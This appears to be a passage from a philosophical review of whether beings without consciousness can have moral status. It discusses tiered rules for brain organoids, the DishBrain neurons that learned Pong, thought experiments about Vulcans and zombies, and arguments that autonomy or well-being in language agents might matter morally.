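The second tier is for organoids that might be conscious. As a rough test, Koplin and Savulescu suggest comparing the organoid with a fetal brain at 20 weeks. They choose 20 weeks to be safe, since some estimates put the beginning of consciousness at around 25 weeks. Researchers should use such organoids only when non-sentient material would not work, use as few as possible and minimize any suffering. The expected benefits must also outweigh the likely harms.

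The third tier covers organoids that could develop advanced cognitive capacities, perhaps because they can interact with their surroundings. Researchers should screen these organoids for such capacities and meet any resulting needs, which might include company.

Shepherd worries that this kind of framework overlooks systems that have morally important capacities but are not conscious. He thinks biologists may soon be able to build such systems by combining organoids with electronics, and gives DishBrain as an example.

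### Neurons that play Pong

*In vitro neurons learn and exhibit sentience* (Kagan, Kitchen and colleagues, 2022) describes DishBrain, a system that connects living neurons to a simplified version of *Pong*, an arcade game in which a player moves a paddle to hit a ball. The researchers grew the neurons on chips that can both stimulate them and record their activity. Some cultures contained about 800,000 cells from mouse embryo brains, and others about a million cells grown from human stem cells.

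Shepherd mistakenly describes DishBrain as a system of organoids. The cultures were single layers of cells, without the three-dimensional structure of an organoid. In *Neurons Embodied in a Virtual World*, Kagan, Duc and colleagues (2022) call them "far less complex than the organoids" that other researchers study. They compare the cultures with Hydrozoa, a group of simple animals related to jellyfish.

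Eight electrodes signalled the ball's position to the neurons through the location and rate of their pulses. The computer read activity in two other areas of the culture and used it to move the paddle up or down. When the paddle hit the ball, the whole culture received a brief, predictable pulse. When it missed, the culture received four seconds of unpredictable stimulation, and the ball set off again in a random direction. The design was based on a theory that living systems act to make their sensory input less surprising. If that theory is right, the neurons should change their activity in ways that avoid the unpredictable stimulation, and the paddle should hit the ball more often.

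Kagan and colleagues compared the first five minutes of play with the next fifteen over 399 sessions. The controls were chips without cells, a simulated paddle that moved at random, and living cultures that controlled the paddle but received no information about the ball. Only the mouse and human cultures that received this information improved, and in the later period their average rallies were longer than those of every control group. The human cultures started worse than most of the controls and finished slightly ahead of the mouse cultures. Results on other measures were less consistent. For instance, the human cultures did not have significantly more long rallies than the chips without cells.

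In a second experiment, the researchers tested the feedback by replacing the pulses after hits and misses with silence. These cultures did not improve significantly over time, although they still did better than cultures that got no feedback at all. Even with full feedback, cultures did not reliably retain what they learned and seemed to relearn the game in each new session.

Kagan and colleagues define the "sentience" in their paper's title as being "responsive to sensory impressions" through adaptive internal processes. This is a much weaker claim than saying that the neurons felt something.

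Under Koplin and Savulescu's rule, a culture like this would probably belong in the lowest tier, because a flat sheet of a million cells does not resemble a fetal brain at 20 weeks. Researchers could then throw it away like other cultured tissue. Someone might put it in the third tier because it interacts with an environment, and screening might then reveal surprising abilities. But Koplin and Savulescu care about such abilities because they could make a conscious being suffer more or give its interests more weight. If screening showed that the culture had these abilities but was definitely not conscious, their reasoning would give it no protection.

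On Shepherd's approach, a regulator would also ask what the culture can do. It learns within a session, but nothing in the experiment suggests that it makes plans, cares about anything or is aware of itself. It is unclear whether it even wants to hit the ball, because the experimenters chose that goal and the neurons may have just settled into activity that led to less noise. The culture would probably get no protection under this rule either.

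The two approaches would differ on how to treat a more capable successor. Suppose a later system remembered what it learned for months, chose between several goals and gave up an immediate reward for a larger one later. If researchers were confident that it was not conscious, Koplin and Savulescu would still let them treat it as tissue, but Shepherd would want them to consider whether it mattered. How to protect it is less clear, and Shepherd does not discuss this. Anaesthetics and limits on suffering would be pointless, so protection might mean not erasing its memory or blocking its projects without a good reason.

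Extra rules would also have drawbacks. Sawai and colleagues (2021), a group that included Shepherd, received a reply from Kagan, Duc and colleagues, two of whom work for Cortical Labs, the company that employs DishBrain's lead researcher. Kagan and Duc's group objects to precautions when there is no clear evidence of consciousness, and points out that organoids can replace experiments on mice and monkeys. If regulators restrict organoids, more of those animals may be used in experiments. This objection is even more serious for proposals to protect systems that nobody thinks are conscious, because the animals very probably are.

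Recent writing on organoids has mostly continued to focus on consciousness. *Dimensions of Consciousness and the Moral Status of Brain Organoids* (2024) concludes that it is too soon to give organoids any moral status, and calls for studies that could show whether they have a morally significant kind of consciousness. The legal paper *Human Brain Organoid Research and Applications* (2024) considers developed cognitive capacities alongside experiences with and without valence, but treats all three as types of consciousness. Research on DishBrain has also continued, with *Dynamic Network Plasticity and Sample Efficiency in Biological Neural Cultures* (2025) comparing its cultures with deep reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error.

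### Which features would count

A regulator following Shepherd's advice would need a list of features to look for. Shepherd collects several from other philosophers, including self-awareness, cognitive sophistication, emotional states, the ability to plan and having a story about one's own life. He suspects that "cognitive sophistication" is too broad to be useful. He would rather begin with things that seem valuable in themselves, such as achievement, knowledge and relationships of care, and then work out which capacities a being needs to have them.

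The choice greatly affects who gets protection. A chess program might qualify if planning were enough, and so might a plant that grows towards the light if pursuing a goal were enough. Requiring relationships of care and self-respect would exclude both, but probably many animals too. In a footnote prompted by a referee, Shepherd says that ordinary beliefs about which things have minds or moral status could be very wrong, and that people should be willing to change their minds about plants if the evidence supports doing so. This attitude is reasonable, but a regulator could not apply it without knowing what to look for evidence of.

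Veit and Browning complained that Shepherd makes no positive case for any of these features. They accept that recognising several grounds of moral status could have benefits, but think it would improve policy only if someone could establish that the additional grounds matter. *Do You Mind?* (2023), another reply in the same issue, was more favourable and called his argument for considering a broader range of psychological features "defensible".

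Veit and Browning ask for too much if they mean that nothing should influence policy until someone has established that it matters. Birch's rule protects animals before anyone has established that they are sentient, and Shepherd wants similar caution about a moral question. But their complaint is a serious problem for anyone who tries to apply Shepherd's proposal. The result of the invented calculation above depended heavily on the 50% chance that an entity's other features are enough. Without an account of which features matter and why, a regulator could just as easily have chosen 1% or 90%.

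Another difficulty is whether a being could have these features without being conscious. Functionalists about consciousness hold that a system is conscious if its internal states play the right roles, whatever it is made of. If they are right, a system that did everything a self-aware, emotional being does might have to be conscious, and Shepherd's proposal would not protect any additional beings. He acknowledges in another footnote that unless some version of functionalism is true, a system could show all the outward signs of emotion or self-awareness and still lack consciousness. He also accepts that philosophers dispute whether emotion, pain and self-awareness can exist without consciousness.

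Even if functionalism is true, whether a system is conscious depends on which functional roles produce consciousness. Niikawa and colleagues describe two theories that give different answers. On a first-order theory, a system is conscious if its representations of the world are ready for use in further thought. Almost anything that could plan would probably meet this condition. On a higher-order theory, the system must also represent its own representations, and it might plan and learn very well without doing that. If the higher-order theory is right, Shepherd's proposal would still matter for capable systems that lacked this self-monitoring.

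## Since 2024: beings without feelings and agents without consciousness

In *Sentience, Vulcans, and zombies*, Shepherd (2024) came closer than he had in 2023 to defending a particular alternative to consciousness as a basis for moral status. He asked what could explain the moral importance of consciousness and found that the explanations he considered either had serious gaps or also seemed to apply to non-conscious beings.

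Shepherd compares three positions. Valence sentientism says that only beings with good or bad feelings have moral significance. Broad sentientism says that a being must be conscious but need not feel anything good or bad. Non-necessitarianism says that consciousness may be enough for moral significance but is not necessary. Shepherd uses "moral significance" to mean moral status, well-being or value in a being's mental life, and someone could hold different positions about each. He lists his 2018 book as a defence of valence sentientism.

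### Vulcans and angels

In his 2022 book *Reality+*, Chalmers imagined beings he called Vulcans, after the unemotional species in *Star Trek*. A Vulcan is conscious but never feels pleasure, pain or any emotion. It may still want to advance science or help those around it, and it pursues these goals because it values them. Chalmers thinks it would be monstrous to kill one for a trivial reason. The philosopher David DeGrazia had described a similar case, of angels who feel nothing and do certain things simply because they are right. He concluded that angels have no moral status, because a being that does not care emotionally whether its aims succeed has nothing at stake.

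Shepherd finds both verdicts somewhat compelling. A Vulcan can seem like a clever computer that we could turn off without worry. But the longer he thinks about the case, the less sure he is that a Vulcan's mental life has no value.

A valence sentientist could reply that Vulcans are impossible because sophisticated thinking always involves some feeling, such as effort or curiosity. Shepherd agrees that human thinking is full of such feelings but doubts that every possible mind must have them. Chalmers adds that neuroscientists distinguish the brain's system for wanting from its system for liking and argue that each can work without the other.

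Chalmers also has an argument for readers who feel no sympathy for Vulcans. He imagines humans whose feelings are all extremely faint. If they matter as much as other people, it is hard to see how losing those faint feelings could make such a large moral difference. If they matter much less, then real people with a narrow emotional range presumably matter less than others, which Chalmers finds monstrous. This is a serious problem for valence sentientism, and especially for Shepherd's 2021 framework, which tied value to the richness of felt experience. But someone could use a similar argument against broad sentientism, because a barely conscious being is also only slightly different from a zombie.

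### What consciousness might add

Valence sentientists can easily explain why feelings matter, since agony is bad and joy is good because of how they feel. They can also appeal to the resonance constraint, Peter Railton's idea that what is good for someone must be something they would find attractive to some degree, at least if they were rational and aware.

Shepherd still agrees with Lee that a life containing only an experience of slight brightness has no value. Broad sentientists, who think that Vulcans matter because they are conscious, must therefore explain what a Vulcan's consciousness has that the experience of brightness lacks.

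Chalmers had described the Vulcan's conscious life as rich, so perhaps experience becomes valuable once it is rich enough. Shepherd doubts that adding sounds, textures and thoughts, none of them valuable without feeling, would eventually produce something valuable. This objection is weaker than it looks, because a painting can be valuable even if none of its brushstrokes is. His better objection uses the example of an organoid that has something like a visual cortex and responds to light. He thinks this passive mind would have no more interests than a plant, even if it experienced vivid and beautiful scenes. And if a Vulcan differs from the organoid because its thinking is more sophisticated, then sophisticated thinking may be what matters, and zombies are capable of it too.

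Birch, who proposed the precautionary rule for animals, suggests that a Vulcan has morally important interests because it can reflect on its goals and endorse them, and that consciousness raises its status because the Vulcan consciously registers whether those interests succeed or fail. Shepherd asks why the registering has to be conscious, since there is nothing valuable about consciously registering that the sun is setting. A defender might borrow G. E. Moore's idea that a whole can be worth more than its parts, and say that an interest and its conscious registration form such a whole. Shepherd replies that zombies can register their interests too. That is true, but it does not show that a zombie's registering would be worth as much as a conscious being's.

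Shepherd thinks the best option is acquaintance, the kind of direct contact a person has with her own headache. It resembles what he called presence in 2018, and it gives consciousness a role that other mental processes may not be able to fill. He doubts that acquaintance is valuable in itself, because his acquaintance with a slight breeze on his arm does not seem to matter morally. But acquaintance with something valuable might be valuable in itself.

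It is hard to find enough valuable things for a Vulcan to be acquainted with. If it can be acquainted only with its own experiences, few of them will be valuable without feeling. Shepherd's suggested examples are the loss of a sense of self in intense meditation, the experience of performing an action perfectly, and the strange perceptions that hallucinogens cause. These might be enough to refute valence sentientism, but they are too rare to explain why a Vulcan would matter as much as a human.

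Some philosophers think people can be acquainted with more than their experiences. Shepherd borrows a test from Matt Duncan, on which a person is acquainted with something that seems present to her if she cannot doubt that it exists and can rule out every sceptical scenario in which it does not. Duncan argues that the self passes this test. A person could doubt that her friend is there, so she is not acquainted with the friend's kindness. Shepherd thinks that none of the usual goods on objective lists, such as achievement and friendship, clearly passes the test, though he leaves open whether a Vulcan could be acquainted with moral facts.

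### Knowing what is valuable

Suppose Vulcans matter because they have contact with valuable things. Shepherd points out that acquaintance is only one kind of contact. Knowledge is another, and people can get it through testimony or inference. A zombie could apparently know that a painting is beautiful or that self-sacrifice is noble. Asked why it was watching a sunset, it could say that sunsets are beautiful and take its mind off everyday concerns.

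Shepherd is "very tempted" to conclude that a being who knows what is valuable and makes plans accordingly deserves a chance to carry them out. He limits this conclusion to moral status, allowing that the zombie's mental states may have no value in their own right and that its life may not be able to go well or badly for it. This is a large change from 2018, when he based the moral status of minds on the value of their experiences.

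A broad sentientist could answer that knowing a painting is beautiful is a poor substitute for seeing its beauty. Someone who has only read about the painting is missing something, but that does not lower her moral status. Chalmers, who refers to Shepherd on this point, suggests that acquaintance may be what makes things meaningful to conscious beings. He treats this as an optional addition to his view and allows that zombies might have a partial kind of well-being without it.

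The most direct way to resist Shepherd's argument is to deny that zombies know anything. The philosopher Declan Smithies ties thinking to rationality. On his account, a rational belief is roughly one that would survive an ideal process of critical reflection. He concludes that a mental state can play a rational role only if its subject can introspect it, and he holds that introspection requires consciousness.

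Shepherd gives two answers. First, he proposes defining introspection by what it does. If a system could monitor and report its own states as humans do, he thinks it would make sense to say that it introspects, even if nobody knew whether it was conscious. Second, he says that humans already have unconscious beliefs and intentions that play rational roles. For example, people make unconscious inferences and adjust their actions sensibly without being aware of it.

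The evidence about humans is inconclusive because it all comes from conscious people. It suggests that a particular belief can function without consciousness, but a mind with no consciousness at all might still be unable to have beliefs. Shepherd therefore has to rely mainly on his functional account of introspection, which a follower of Smithies would reject.

### Agents with plans

Shepherd then considers a simpler explanation, that a non-conscious being could matter because it is a sophisticated agent. He takes this from the moral philosopher Shelly Kagan (not the Kagan of the DishBrain experiments). Kagan imagines a scientist who has captured a small robot and is about to cut it open when its mother runs up and begs for its life. The robots are not sentient, but Kagan has no doubt that it would be wrong to kill the child, because they are "full-blown agents" with plans and ambitions.

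Kriegel disagrees. He says that words such as "desperately" and "angry" lead readers to imagine experiences the robots do not have, and that nobody can harm "a collection of metal plates" by rearranging it. Levy thinks nobody is entitled to be so confident, and suspects that dissecting the robot would be as wrong, or almost as wrong, as dissecting a human child.

Kriegel's warning about language is fair. Shepherd tries not to rely on such verdicts and asks what could explain them. If Vulcans matter because they pursue goals, broad sentientists need to say why a zombie's goals do not count. They could argue that agency requires consciousness, or that agency matters only when it comes with consciousness. Shepherd finds the second option ad hoc, but Chalmers leans towards it. His intuition is that desires without feeling are enough for moral status in a conscious creature but not in a zombie,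 though he says his views on zombies are unsettled.

The philosopher Luke Roelofs tries to connect agency with consciousness through motivation, arguing that a being has moral status only if it has interests, that interests must be able to motivate it, and that this kind of motivation has to be conscious. On this account, a Vulcan would have moral status but a zombie would not. Shepherd sees no reason to accept the claim about motivation.

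Roelofs also says that empathy with a zombie is always a mistake, because zombies claim to feel things they do not feel. Shepherd answers by imagining a zombie Vulcan that makes no false claims and only asks others to respect its plans and values. He finds no good reason why we would owe empathy to a conscious Vulcan but not to this zombie. Unlike the conscious Vulcan, the zombie could not truthfully say that it consciously sees colours, but its request does not depend on such claims, so the example still works.

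Chalmers wrote that with a zombie there is arguably "no one home to mistreat". Shepherd suspects this thought explains much of the appeal of broad sentientism, but it strikes him as false. A zombie would have values, a personality and ambitions, so he thinks someone is home, even if their inner life is hard to imagine.

Shepherd still does not adopt non-necessitarianism. He thinks the appeal to agency gives it an advantage, but intuitions about these cases differ between philosophers and from one example to the next. He concludes that none of the three positions compels "unwavering support" and that all three are reasonable to hold. By April 2026, he had published no further article on moral status and was working mainly on agency and creativity.

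### A chicken or a planet of zombies

Chalmers now calls Shepherd's broad and valence sentientism "consciousness sentientism" and "affective sentientism", respectively. He considers affective sentientism almost obviously false. He is sympathetic to consciousness sentientism but much less certain of it, and tests it with trolley problems. He would save one conscious human over five zombies, but he does not know what to think about a choice between one conscious chicken and a planet of humanlike zombies.

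In practice he would kill the chicken, because he might be wrong about zombies. He says it would be reasonable to save a thousand zombies instead if there were even a one-in-a-thousand chance that each zombie matters as much as a chicken. On a planet with eight billion zombies, the expected loss at those odds would equal eight million chickens. Shepherd recommended this kind of caution in 2023.

Levy, who also cites Shepherd's 2024 paper, thinks consciousness cannot explain why some beings matter more than others. Mice are almost certainly conscious, so if consciousness alone made a being irreplaceable, people could not justify trapping mice to protect their grain. It is also unclear whether humans have the richest experiences, since the mantis shrimp has at least 12 kinds of light-sensitive cell for colour vision and humans have three. Levy prefers to base moral status on functional properties,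 meaning what a mind can do. His argument will persuade only those who already believe that humans matter more than mice, and Shepherd has questioned whether humans matter more than many other animals.

### Respect without welfare

In *Once More, Without Feeling*, Mogensen (2025) gives a fuller account of why agency might matter, and cites Shepherd's paper as an example of doubt that moral status requires consciousness. Mogensen describes Artemis, who might be an alien or a robot. She reflects on her reasons, makes fairly accurate and coherent judgments about what is valuable, understands her options, and was not manipulated into her values. Mogensen argues that this is enough to make her autonomous, even if she never feels anything.

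Most theories of well-being require some capacity for feeling, so perhaps nothing could be good or bad for Artemis. Mogensen argues that people could wrong her anyway. Suppose someone secretly adds meat to a vegan housemate's stew so that the housemate will have enough protein to care for her sick mother. This wrongs the housemate because it disrespects her right to live by her own convictions, whatever it does for her welfare. If respect for autonomy does not depend on welfare, people could owe Artemis respect too.

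This protection would be limited. Mogensen thinks people's duties to help others depend heavily on welfare, so a stranger who needs money for food has a claim on passers-by that a stranger who wants money for a church does not. Others might therefore have to let Artemis pursue her projects but not have to help her with them.

Mogensen does not say whether Artemis would have to be conscious. If autonomy is possible without consciousness, he thinks giving it moral weight only in conscious beings looks like "a kind of prejudice against the unconscious". But he takes seriously several arguments that autonomy requires consciousness. Self-government might need a global workspace, a system that makes information available throughout the mind, and according to some theories such a system produces consciousness. Autonomous agents also need justified beliefs about the world, and Mogensen is inclined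 to think perception justifies beliefs partly through what it is like to perceive.

He supports this last claim with blindsight, a condition in which people who are asked to guess can detect objects they do not consciously see. They do not seem justified in believing that the objects are there. But they also cannot use the information freely in their reasoning, as a capable robot could, so blindsight does not show that they lack justification because they lack experience. If a better argument succeeded, broad sentientists would have the link between agency and consciousness that Shepherd thought would be hard to establish. Semler (2025), in *Moral Agency without Consciousness*, argues against such a link, at least for capacities such as acting and responding to moral reasons.

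### Well-being in language agents

In *AI Wellbeing*, Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025) use well-being to challenge the consciousness requirement. They discuss language agents, programs that use a language model to plan and act. Some agents from 2023 stored their observations and goals as sentences in text files, and these sentences helped determine what the agents did next. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argue that these stored observations and goals would qualify as beliefs and desires under many leading theories. Another agent, Voyager, played the video game *Minecraft* and added each skill it learned to a growing library. They suggest that systems like this could come to have significant well-being on theories that identify a good life with developing one's capacities.

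They also defend a principle they call Simple Connection, according to which anything that can possess a welfare good, such as knowledge or a satisfied desire, can have well-being. To argue that well-being does not also require consciousness, they imagine giving a zombie a single, unchanging experience of white. If its satisfied desires did not benefit it before, it is hard to see why they would now. They make the same argument about a constant mild pleasure.

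Veit (2026) replies in *Is consciousness required for AI welfare?* without discussing Shepherd. He points out that even if health is a welfare good, plants can be healthy without having well-being. He agrees that the experience of white would change nothing, because he thinks well-being requires feelings. He would count the zombie with the constant pleasure as capable of well-being, but its desires would still not benefit it because the pleasure is unconnected to them. He thinks that if an AI felt motivated to help someone and felt satisfied when it succeeded, its success would be good for it.

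The plant example is a good objection to Simple Connection, though Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini could deny that health is a welfare good. Veit's other reply is harder to reconcile with the rest of his view. He grants for the sake of argument that a welfare good need not involve experience, and says only that its owner must be able to feel. Yet he also says that a desire matters to his welfare only if he has consciously experienced it at least once. This second condition applies to the desire itself, which brings him close to the view that a welfare good must involve experience.

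Recent papers on AI differ on whether to assume that consciousness is necessary for moral status. *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment* (2025) gives several grounds, including agency and desire, that together make it plausible that an AI could matter morally without being conscious. *Artificial Persons* (2026) considers only AI systems stipulated to have no experience at all. *How to Navigate Uncertainty About AI Consciousness* (2026) assumes that sentience is both necessary and sufficient for moral status, but acknowledges that some philosophers reject this.
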